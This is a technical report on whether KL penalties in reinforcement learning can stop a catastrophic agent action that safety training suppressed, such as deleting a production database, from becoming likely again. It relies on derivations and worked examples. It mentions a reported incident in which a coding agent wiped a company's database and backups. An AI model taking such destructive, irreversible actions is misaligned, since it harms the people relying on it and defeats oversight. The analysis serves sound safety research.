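# KL penalties toward a safety-trained reference model: can they stop suppressed catastrophic actions from returning?

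## The suppressed action, the later training and the penalty

A KL penalty is a term that developers add to the objective when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the score of the model being trained, called the policy (π), as its behaviour moves away from that of a second, usually frozen model, called the reference model (q). KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

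If the reference model has already been safety-trained, the KL penalty also looks like a safety device. Suppose safety training left an agent almost no chance of taking some catastrophic action, such as deleting a production database. A penalty for departing from the safety-trained model should then prevent relapse, meaning the action's return to higher probability. It is much less clear whether the penalty can do this before the agent has taken the action even once. There seems to be no published experiment that follows an action with near-zero probability through later training of this kind, so much of the argument has to rest on derivation and on worked examples with invented numbers.

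### How an action becomes rare

An agent built on a language model works in steps. It reads the task and everything that has happened so far (the context), emits an action such as a shell command or a database query, reads the result and goes on. At each step the network computes a number for every option, its logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

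Strictly speaking, the model chooses among tokens, the word fragments that make up its output, and a command's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a command has three tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, its probability is one in a billion. For most purposes here, we can treat the whole command as a single action.

A softmax gives every action with a finite logit a probability above zero. An action with probability 10⁻⁹ has a logit about 20.7 below the natural logarithm of the softmax denominator. Because the denominator sums the exponentiated logits of all the actions, an action's probability can rise while its own logit stays the same, if the other actions' logits fall.

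The database example resembles a reported incident. In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, says that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the company's production database and backups with a single call to its cloud provider. Nothing in the article indicates that training had first suppressed the deletion and then revived it, so the case illustrates the harm but is not evidence of relapse.

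Developers can make such an action rare without waiting for the agent to commit it. The plainest way is to train on demonstrations: someone records safe behaviour in a risky context, training raises the probability of the recorded action, and the softmax takes the difference from everything else. Preference pairs aim at the bad action directly. Each pair holds a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻ for the same context, and a common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works from such pairs alone. Its loss, as *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) sets it out, comes to

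$$-\ln\sigma(\beta_{\mathrm{DPO}}\,\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}-\ln\frac{q_0(y^+)}{q_0(y^-)}$$

averaged over the pairs, where σ is the logistic function and q₀ is the model before this round of training. A gradient step raises ln π(y⁺) and lowers ln π(y⁻), with a weight proportional to 1 − σ(β_DPO Δ). The weight shrinks as the pair comes apart, but slowly. At the common setting β_DPO = 0.1, a pair whose odds have already shifted by a factor of e²⁰, some 500 million, still carries a weight of 0.12. So nothing in the loss itself prevents it from driving a rejected action down to one in a billion.

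A model can evidently learn to avoid mistakes that only other models made, so the rejected outputs used in training need not be its own. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) ran 27 language models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, and had evaluator models score the 3,888 resulting trajectories for safety from 0 to 3. He then trained four models on pairs of trajectories whose scores differed by at least two points. One of them, Mistral NeMo 12B, had contributed no trajectories, yet its results resembled those of the other three. The safety scores are averages over whole trajectories, though, and cannot be converted into a probability for any single action.

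A model may also still be able to take an action to which it assigns low probability. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports work by Lee and colleagues on DPO's internal mechanism, which suggests that DPO teaches a model to bypass or suppress harmful behaviour from pretraining without removing it. This report therefore uses the term "suppressed action", written c.

### Why reinforcement learning comes next

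Safety training of this kind tends to make an agent cautious. Plaut found a negative linear relation between safety and helpfulness across all of his training configurations (R² = 0.77), so a developer who stopped after this training would probably have a safer agent that finished fewer tasks. The offline data are also fixed, and they cover the mistakes of the models that produced them.

On-policy reinforcement learning deals with both complaints. The developer lets the current policy attempt tasks, scores each attempt (a rollout), and adjusts the network so that the actions in better-than-average rollouts become more likely. The scoring often uses an automatic check such as a test suite. Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to new conditions better than those of imitation. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert cites a visual navigation study by Chu and colleagues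 in which the experimenters changed the rules after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new rules from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning on examples cut it to 1.3%.

The weakness here is that the policy receives reward only for actions it actually takes. A developer can add a very large negative reward for deletion, but it will change nothing as long as no rollout contains a deletion.

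### The objective and the two directions of KL

With the penalty in place, training maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}$$

for each context, where r is the reward. The quantity ln(π(a)/q(a)) is the log-ratio, and the coefficient β, the penalty strength, converts it into units of reward. At β = 0.001 an action that is a thousand times likelier under the policy than under the reference model costs 0.001 × ln 1000, or about 0.007, each time the policy takes it. In practice developers usually compute the charge token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, and add the charges up over the output.

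KL(π‖q) is the reverse KL, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's own actions. The forward KL, KL(q‖π), averages the opposite log-ratio over the reference model's actions. The two can differ a great deal. Take a context with only two actions, "ask first" and "delete". The reference model deletes with probability 0.01 and the policy with probability 0.5. Then

- reverse KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61
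- forward KL = 0.99 ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now let the reference model's probability of deletion be 10⁻⁹ and leave the policy at 0.5. The reverse KL jumps to 9.67, and the forward KL barely moves, to 0.69. However rare deletion becomes under the reference model, the forward KL of this policy never passes ln 2.

The reverse direction is thus the natural choice for keeping a policy away from actions that the reference model would hardly ever take. It is also convenient, since the samples come from the policy's own rollouts. Its drawback is that the formula weights each log-ratio by π(a), which starts out tiny for a suppressed action.

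### What the penalty was for

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) brought the penalty into language modelling for reasons unrelated to catastrophic actions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they trained GPT-2 against a reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons of text. The penalty acted as an entropy bonus, which kept the output varied, and it held the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was still valid. In their style tasks, the human labellers judged only style, so the penalty was also what kept the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from the starting model, the reward rose and the samples became less natural.

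Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add that the penalty would still be needed even if the reward were perfect. Without it, if a single output has the highest reward, the best policy produces that output every time. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list three problems that the penalty is meant to mitigate: language drift, over-optimisation of the reward, and catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier abilities during later training. Forgetting is the closest of these to relapse, because a model can forget safe behaviour too.

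Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) make the safety argument for a KL penalty in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the base policy (their name for the reference model) gives an action a tiny probability and the new policy does not, the reverse KL is large, even where other measures of distance stay small. Keeping the reverse KL small should therefore keep very bad outcomes unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy.

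They also argue that this comfort depends on the base policy. In a situation unlike any in its data, a model that has learned to imitate trustworthy people must give some probability to actions those people would never take, because the data do not rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability with only a small increase in KL. They prove a version of this for an idealised Bayesian imitator, however careful the people it imitates. After an unprecedented event, there is a policy that gets nearly maximal reward and has a small KL from the imitator, provided that the event and the reward function both have short descriptions.

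Part of this objection does not apply to a reference model that developers have deliberately trained against deletion, because its low probability for c comes from explicit examples. The objection still applies in contexts that look nothing like those examples. Below, we assume that q(c) is low where it matters, which is the favourable case for the penalty.

### A running example and three questions

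The numbers in this example are hypothetical. After safety training, a database agent undergoes reinforcement learning with the safety-trained model as its reference. In one hazardous context, where the agent holds credentials for the production database, the reference model gives the deletion command c a probability of q(c) = 10⁻⁹, and the policy π starts at the same value. The penalty strength is β = 0.001. Lambert notes that some recent recipes for agents have no KL penalty. Each update uses 1,000 visits to the hazardous context, and something in the training raises ln π(c) by 0.01 per update until the policy produces a deletion.

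That drift is an assumption, held constant for simplicity. On-policy training does typically take small steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) derives a limit on the KL between the policies before and after a single update, and reports that the change stayed bounded even in a run without a KL term. But KL weights each action by its probability, so an action at 10⁻⁹ can become many times more or less likely while KL stays within the limit. The limit therefore neither supports nor excludes the figure of 0.01.

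Without drift, the agent would produce one deletion per million updates on average. With drift, π(c) grows tenfold every 230 updates. After about 885 updates, π(c) is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, some 7,000 times its initial value, and there is still about an even chance that no rollout has included a deletion.

Whether the penalty would prevent this breaks up into three questions, which discussions of KL penalties easily run together.

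*Does the optimum of the objective keep c rare?* The policy that maximises J has a known form, which Korbak and colleagues give as

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,q(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If deletion earns exactly what every other action earns, π*(c) is 10⁻⁹, as in the reference model, and if it earns less, π*(c) is lower still. But suppose that deletion earns slightly more, say because an empty database passes some badly written test. At β = 0.001 an advantage of 0.0207 in reward is enough to make deletion as likely as all the other actions together. The answer thus turns on the reward.

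A recent argument that the penalty does preserve safety has the same dependence. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which studies training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, shows that the optimum has exactly the reference model's rate of safe outputs if safety and success are statistically independent under the reference model. Independence may be approximately true for mathematics problems, but it is in doubt for an agent with write access to a database, since a destructive shortcut may also complete the task. For cases without independence, the paper limits the change in the safety rate to the square root of the χ² divergence between the optimum and the reference model. This limit is uninformative once χ² reaches 1, because no rate can change by more than 1, and χ² reaches that level when training raises success on a task from one half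 to near certainty.

The action c can be much more likely during training than at the optimum, because real runs stop well before the optimum or miss it. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and treat failures in the two as different kinds of failure. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of KL, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to steer towards a chosen value. In the running example, π*(c) could be 10⁻⁹ and the policy could still give c a probability of 10⁻⁵ at update 900.

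*Does the penalty act before the first sample?* Training code does not normally compute the sum over all actions in the definition of KL. In the implementation that Lambert shows, both models compute log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position of a rollout, but the program keeps only those of the tokens that the policy generated. If deletion were a single token, its log-ratio would be in memory at each of the 1,000 visits but would never enter the penalty. Any restraint on c before the first sampled deletion would have to come indirectly, from penalties on other actions that affect c's probability through the softmax.

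## How training on other actions changes the probability of an unsampled one

The running example assumes that ln π(c) rises by 0.01 per update even though no rollout contains a deletion. This can happen in two ways. The probabilities of all actions in a context sum to one, so when the common actions become less likely, others become more likely. The network also computes the probabilities of every action in every context from the same weights, so an update on one action shifts the probabilities of others.

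### Separate logits

Suppose first that each action in the hazardous context has a logit of its own, which training can adjust without touching the rest. No language model works this way, but the case isolates the first mechanism. The policy samples an action a with advantage A (its reward minus the average reward), and training takes a gradient step of size η on A ln π(a). Each logit then changes by

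$$\Delta z_b=\eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[b=a]-\pi(b))$$

where the first term in the bracket is one for the sampled action and zero for every other. Deletion was not sampled, so its own logit changes by −ηAπ(c), which is practically nothing at 10⁻⁹. The softmax denominator does change, however. For small steps the result is

$$\Delta\ln\pi(c)\approx-\eta A\,(\pi(a)-S),\qquad S=\sum_b\pi(b)^2$$

S is the average probability of the actions that the policy samples. Punishing an action whose probability is above S raises π(c), the probability of the unsampled action, and punishing one whose probability is below S lowers it. Rewarding an action has the opposite effect in each case.

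Say the agent runs a database migration with probability 0.6, asks first with probability 0.3 and takes a backup with probability 0.1, so S is 0.46. A rollout that ran the migration gets an advantage of −1, and the step size is 0.1.

| Action | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the migration | 0.6 | −0.04 | 0.584 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | +0.03 | 0.313 |
| Take a backup | 0.1 | +0.01 | 0.102 |
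| Delete (c) | 10⁻⁹ | +10⁻¹⁰ | 1.014 × 10⁻⁹ |

The probability of deletion has risen by 1.4%. If the step had instead punished asking first, π(c) would have fallen by 1.8%. Rewarding the backup with an advantage of +1 would have raised π(c) by 3.6%, because that step lowers the logits of the two more common actions.

These gains have a limit. Plain gradient steps leave the sum of the logits unchanged, and c's own logit hardly moves, so π(c) is highest when the common actions are equally likely. From the starting point in the table, the total gain is at most a factor of 1.27. The gain can be larger if the policy starts out more lopsided. If the agent asks first 99.9% of the time and otherwise proceeds, training that makes the two equally likely multiplies π(c) by 16. If training continues until the agent proceeds 99.9% of the time, π(c) returns to its starting value.

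With two actions, normalisation alone could produce the running example's 7,000-fold growth only if the rarer one started at a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and training would then hardly ever sample that action either. So this mechanism can raise the probability of c, but it is not enough on its own to cause a relapse.

### Shared weights

In a real network, the update from a batch of sampled actions aᵢ in contexts sᵢ moves the weights along the sum of the gradients of ln π(aᵢ|sᵢ), each multiplied by its advantage. The effect on deletion in the hazardous context s is, to first order,

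$$\Delta\ln\pi(c|s)\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,\big\langle\nabla\ln\pi(c|s),\,\nabla\ln\pi(a_i|s_i)\big\rangle$$

The inner product is positive if the weight change that makes aᵢ more likely also makes c more likely. In that case, rewarding aᵢ raises the probability of c, and punishing aᵢ lowers it.

This formula does not scale the influence down by π(c). When π(c) is small, the absolute change in probability is small, but the proportional change need not be. With a step size of 0.1, an advantage of 1 and an inner product of 0.1, ln π(c) rises by 0.01, whether π(c) is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁹. If the influence stays constant, 885 such updates raise π(c) 7,000-fold, as in the running example.

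Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the same influence into three factors. The first is how the loss pushes the logits in the context being trained on. The second, the empirical neural tangent kernel, consists of inner products between the gradients of the logits in two contexts, and measures how similarly the network treats them. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities, and is no smaller for a rare action than for a common one. Their analysis assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training, an assumption they checked on image classifiers and language models.

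For an agent, the obvious route to c goes through the same command in a harmless context. Dropping a table is often the right thing to do in a test database. If only the last layer of the network learns, rewarding the command there changes its logit in the production context by

$$\Delta z_c=\eta A\,\big(\phi(s)\cdot\phi(s')\big)\,(1-\pi(c|s'))$$

where φ(s) and φ(s′) are the vectors with which the network represents the production and the test context. The more alike the two vectors are, the more of the reward's effect carries over. Safety training presumably taught the network to keep such contexts apart, but it need not have made the vectors orthogonal. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour spreads to unrelated contexts, is a more dramatic case of influence across contexts.

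Ren and Sutherland also observed this influence directly. They fine-tuned language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preferred answers from preference datasets and measured the log-probabilities of responses that were not the training target every 25 updates. The rejected answer to the same question, rephrasings of the preferred answer and even an unrelated English sentence became more likely at first and then less likely. Strings of random words became less likely throughout. The preferred answer to one question kept getting more likely as a reply to a different question, because the effect of training on it for its own question carried over.

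Many of these responses had log-probabilities between −100 and −180, or probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Training can therefore considerably change the probability of outputs that the model would practically never sample. But these responses were improbable because they were long, and no earlier training had suppressed them. The training was also supervised.

Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning, mostly with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples several attempts at the same task and computes each one's advantage from its reward relative to the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalizing wrong attempts can make the probability of correct ones barely rise or even fall. A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which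 studies agents that use tools, shows that this effect is stronger when the wrong attempt had a low probability and when the network represents it similarly to the correct one. Both papers concern correct answers that lose probability. With a positive advantage, the same formula would raise the probability of a dangerous action that resembles a rewarded one, but neither paper measures this.

### The squeezing effect

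When training punishes an output that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to the most likely output, and most of the others lose probability as well. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a softmax classifier with a trainable last layer, the punished label always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining labels always gains it. The other labels only tend to lose probability, and this tendency strengthens as the distribution becomes more peaked and the punished label less likely.

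They illustrate it with a classifier of 50 classes that puts most of its probability on classes 5 to 11. When they punished class 11, the most likely class, its probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the remaining classes hardly changed. When they punished class 42, which had a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the probability of class 11 rose sharply and that of every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The calculation with separate logits shows the same pattern. If π(a) is close to zero, punishing action a lowers the probability of every action whose probability is below S.

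DPO on fixed pairs often has this effect, since the rejected output usually comes from another model and may be improbable under the model being trained. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the model's top choice at each token, summed over all tokens, rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs.

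A catastrophic action suppressed by offline training is an extreme case of an improbable rejected output. DPO's push against a rejected output weakens only slowly as the model separates it from the preferred one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this weakening is often too slight for "easy negatives", rejected outputs that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that pushing an output down amounts to reversing the sign of the learning rate. Such an update lacks the convergence guarantees of ordinary gradient descent, which minimises a well-defined loss.

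Suppression may therefore leave the hazardous context with one very dominant action, and c is then rare partly because that action dominates. Later reinforcement learning that makes an overcautious agent's action probabilities more even removes this part of c's rarity, as in the sixteen-fold rise above. The dominant action also need not be the safe one, because squeezing favours whatever the model already preferred. In the database example, that could be running the migration without asking. However, Ren and Sutherland note that the push on the preferred output offsets squeezing where the preferred and rejected outputs share exactly the same context, as they do at the first token where they differ.

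During on-policy training, squeezing is a smaller concern for c because training punishes only the actions the policy samples, and most of those are common. When a rare action is sampled and punished, squeezing tends to lower the probability of c along with the other improbable actions in that context. Ren and Sutherland's remedy for squeezing suits catastrophic actions poorly, because it first trains the model on the rejected answers too, so that they are no longer improbable when DPO begins. In the database example, this would mean training the agent to delete before DPO trains it not to.

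### How penalising common actions could protect c

Shared weights can also make the penalty more effective. In its standard form, the penalty adjusts the reward for each sampled action according to its log-ratio, so a common action gets a small punishment if it has become more likely than under the reference model and a small reward if it has become less likely. These corrections also change the probability of c, through the same inner products as the task reward.

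Suppose safety training made deletion rare by giving the network a general disposition to ask before any irreversible step. Reinforcement learning for speed then weakens that disposition. The agent asks less often in thousands of harmless contexts, its log-ratios there move away from zero, and the penalty pushes the policy back toward the reference model. If this restores the disposition, deletion becomes rarer again even though the policy never sampled it. This is the best case for the penalty, and it is plausible for behaviour that depends on broad features of the network.

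Even then, the protection depends on β. Suppose "ask first" and "proceed" each have probability one half under the reference model, and training can move the policy only along one direction in weight space. Moving along it shifts the log-odds between the two actions, and each unit of this shift raises the log-probability of deletion, ln π(c), by 5. The penalised objective is highest where the shift equals the difference in reward divided by β. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.001 for proceeding moves the policy to 73% against 27% and makes deletion 148 times as likely. At β = 0.05, the same advantage makes deletion only 11% more likely. Pass-or-fail rewards can differ by as much as 1 between two actions, and with a difference that large, neither penalty would limit the shift much.

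### On-policy data or the penalty?

On-policy training seems to preserve old behaviour fairly well even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and a KL coefficient of zero. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method, then measured accuracy on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task improved, accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can showed the same contrast.

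To find out what predicts forgetting, they used an image classifier small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. As it learned to label digits as odd or even, it could forget how to classify clothing. The forward KL between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task's inputs, predicted the forgetting with an R² of 0.96. The reverse KL reached 0.93, and measures of change in the weights reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the fit with KL was looser (R² = 0.71). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 0.96 from the small classifier.

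Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to its on-policy data, since a policy that learns from its own samples reweights outputs it already produces. To test this, they compared four objectives on the chemistry task. GRPO and a simpler on-policy method that only reinforces correct answers forgot little. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO, an offline method that also punishes wrong answers, forgot more. Punishing wrong answers therefore does not explain the difference in forgetting.

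They also prove that, for a pass-or-fail reward and a suitably simple family of policies, policy-gradient training ends at the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the initial policy. If the family includes every distribution, that policy is the initial one restricted to successful outputs. On a task with a 10% initial success rate, an action with probability 10⁻⁹ would then rise to 10⁻⁸ if it passes the check and disappear if it fails. This is reassuring about c only in the contexts used for training, because the theorem does not constrain the policy in a hazardous context outside them. The paper also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly cover neural networks, because their policies do not form a suitably simple family.

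Two other studies removed an explicit KL penalty to see whether it mattered. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0 on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). Gains and forgetting were similar with and without the penalty, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The researchers also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's group-based advantage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, in percentage points, was:

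| Trained on | Supervised fine-tuning | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 27.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 38.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 36.4 | −0.8 | −0.5 |

Negative values are gains. Supervised training on answers that the model generated at the start of each epoch also caused little or no forgetting, which again suggests that forgetting depends on where the data comes from.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on seven datasets in sequence. Accuracy on the first dataset, ScienceQA, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% after supervised training, while reinforcement learning largely preserved performance on the earlier tasks. Their main runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.01, but they conclude from ablations that the penalty was not the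 main reason for the stability. They argue that reinforcement learning concentrates its updates on examples the model can already partly solve, and that examples beyond its ability cause few harmful updates.

The studies disagree about the mechanism but agree that the explicit penalty contributed little. This counts somewhat against the best case above, because if corrections on common actions did much to preserve old behaviour, removing them should have led to more forgetting. However, on-policy training may have kept the models so close to their starting point that the penalty had little to correct. Results could differ in runs with more distant goals. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with mixtures of bell curves, reinforcement learning also began to forget as the target moved further away.

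### Why one particular action can escape

All these experiments measure forgetting as a loss of accuracy, averaged over many questions. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but averaged the results with those of the other tasks. An increase in an action's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ in one kind of context would not show up in such an average. It also would not show up in the forward KL, the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*, because that measure weights each action by its probability under the original model.

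KL is also an imperfect predictor of forgetting in general. Across their models, methods and datasets, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and the drop in performance on other tasks. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, for example, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers gave a KL of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points. Fine-tuning on a larger model's answers gave a higher KL (48.4) but a smaller drop (28.9 points).

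A correction that brings the common actions closer to the reference model can still raise c along the way. Suppose training has turned the earlier agent with separate logits, which asks first 99.9% of the time under the reference model, into one that proceeds 99.9% of the time. The penalty now pushes it back towards asking. When the two actions become equally likely, deletion is 16 times as likely as it was before the correction began. With shared weights, whether c rises or falls depends on the inner products, which neither the reward nor the penalty controls.

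π(c) can also rise without changing the common actions in a way the penalty would correct. Suppose c's logit rises while the others stay fixed. After 885 updates in the running example, π(c) has reached 7 × 10⁻⁶ and every other action has become less likely by the same 0.0007%, so their log-ratios all equal about −7 × 10⁻⁶. Training compares each sampled action with the average, so equal penalties cancel out. Until the policy samples a deletion, the penalties on its rollouts cannot push π(c) back down.

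## The penalty's pull on an action that has not been sampled

A penalty estimated from rollouts misses deletion when no rollout contains one. In the running example, an exact penalty, computed over every action the agent could have taken, does pull π(c) down even then. But the pull is proportional to π(c), so it stays negligible until deletion is already fairly common.

### The exact gradient

Let each action again have its own logit, and write L(a) for its log-ratio. When c's logit rises slightly, each π(b) changes at the rate π(b)(**1**[b=c] − π(c)). Differentiating the reverse KL gives

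$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_c}=\sum_b \pi(b)\,(\mathbf{1}[b=c]-\pi(c))\,(L(b)+1)=\pi(c)\,\big[L(c)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|q)\big]$$

The ones cancel because the probabilities sum to one. At each step, training lowers c's logit by this quantity times β and the step size.

Much of the recent work on this formula concerns distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The teacher corresponds to q. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) proves that the gradient goes to zero as π(c) does. The log-ratio can be large, but it grows only logarithmically and cannot make up for the factor of π(c) that multiplies it. With π(c) at 10⁻⁵ and q(c) at 10⁻⁹, the log-ratio is 9.2 and the gradient is 9.2 × 10⁻⁵. If safety training had pushed q(c) down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the gradient would be only 24 times larger.

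The bracket can also have the wrong sign. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) notes that gradient descent lowers an action's logit only if the action's log-ratio exceeds the KL. If the agent asks first 99.9% of the time under the reference model but now proceeds 99.9% of the time, the KL in that context is 6.9. π(c) can then grow to almost a thousand times its reference value before the penalty starts pushing c's logit down instead of up. The push is tiny in either direction at these probabilities, so its sign matters less than its size.

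Switching to the forward KL would not help here. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives its gradient, π(c) − q(c), alongside that of the reverse KL. The forward gradient is strong for an action that the reference model favours and the policy neglects, but for a suppressed action it can never exceed π(c). When π(c) is 10⁻⁵, it is about nine times weaker than the reverse KL's gradient.

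*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the corresponding gradient for a network with shared weights. It is a sum over all actions of the gradient of each action's logit multiplied by π(a)[L(a) − KL], so the term for c still contains the factor π(c). As long as c is rare, the exact penalty affects it almost entirely through the terms for the common actions, which can either raise or lower c's probability.

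Reverse KL's pull becomes strong later, once the agent takes the action more often. Piskorz and colleagues point out that the log-ratio can produce sharp, even destabilising updates when the student gives appreciable probability to something extremely unlikely under the teacher. In the running example, the gradient on c's logit is about 5.2 when the agent deletes on half of its visits, about 56,000 times as large as when it deletes with probability 10⁻⁵.

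### Batches without a deletion

Training code usually works from the sampled actions alone. The standard unbiased estimate of the KL gradient, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call the vanilla estimate, multiplies the log-ratio of each sampled action by the gradient of its log-probability. Shah and colleagues show that training follows this estimate if it subtracts the plain log-ratio (k1) from the reward. Other estimators behave differently. For n visits to the hazardous context, the estimate for c's logit is

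$$\hat g_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(a_i)\,(\mathbf{1}[a_i=c]-\pi(c))$$

If none of the sampled actions is c, every indicator is zero and the estimate equals −π(c) times the batch's mean log-ratio. Training subtracts β times the estimate, so c's logit changes by +βπ(c) times that mean. The mean log-ratio is an estimate of the KL and is normally positive once training has moved the common actions. The penalty then slightly raises the logit of the unsampled deletion. With a mean log-ratio of 0.1, π(c) = 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.001, the increase is 10⁻⁹.

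Most implementations remove even this pull by subtracting a baseline from the penalty. Tang and Munos describe two baselines. One is the true KL, which is near-optimal but requires the full sum. The other is the leave-one-out average, which compares each sample's log-ratio with the mean of the others. Leave-one-out differences add up to exactly zero over a batch, as do the differences from the group average in GRPO. So when all the samples come from the same context and none is a deletion, the penalty does not change c's logit.

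The penalty therefore lowers the logit of the deletion action c only when the batch contains c. At π(c) = 10⁻⁵, one update in a hundred includes a deletion among its 1,000 visits, and the other 99 apply no correction. A sampled deletion contributes L(c)/n, or 0.0092, to the estimate. With β = 0.001 and a step size of one, it lowers c's logit by 9.2 × 10⁻⁶. Averaged over a hundred updates, this is 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ per update, which matches the exact gradient, so the estimate is unbiased.

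The same sparsity affects the KL value that developers watch during training. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) gives the variance of a single sampled log-ratio at a fixed context as the sum of π(a)(L(a) − KL)² over actions. Suppose that only c's logit has moved and that π(c) has risen ten-thousandfold to 10⁻⁵. The true KL in the hazardous context is then 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the standard deviation of one sample is 0.029, about 350 times as large. A batch without a deletion yields an estimate of −10⁻⁵, because every other action has become marginally less likely. The training log would then show no noticeable sign of the increase in π(c).

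Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that policy-gradient training is slow when the reward hardly varies among the outputs that are probable under the policy. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so training can be arbitrarily slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Similarly, a KL penalty correctly gives the relapsing deletion the largest penalty of any action in the context, but it makes almost no distinction among the actions that the policy actually takes.

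### When the first deletion appears

π(c) can rise about ten-thousandfold before the correction is expected to start. With 1,000 visits per update and π(c) growing by 1% each time, the expected deletions over all past updates add up to 1,000 × π(c)/0.01, or 10⁵ × π(c). This total reaches one when π(c) is 10⁻⁵, after about 920 updates. The timing varies by chance, so in 90% of runs the first deletion would come between updates 624 and 1,031, and in 37% there would be none by update 921.

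The table follows the average, assuming the drift continues. The last column is β = 0.001 times the exact gradient on c's logit, again with a step size of one.

| Update | π(c) | Expected deletions so far | Batches without a deletion | Average pull per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 99.99% | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 921 | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 99% | 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,151 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 90% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
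| 1,382 | 10⁻³ | 100 | 37% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,612 | 10⁻² | 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The drift adds 0.01 to c's logit every update, so the penalty is still about sixty times too weak to offset it when the agent deletes the database on one visit in a hundred. The first sampled deletion changes little unless it receives a negative reward. A reward of −1 would lower c's logit by 0.001, which is over a hundred times the effect of the KL penalty on the same sample but only a tenth of one update's drift.

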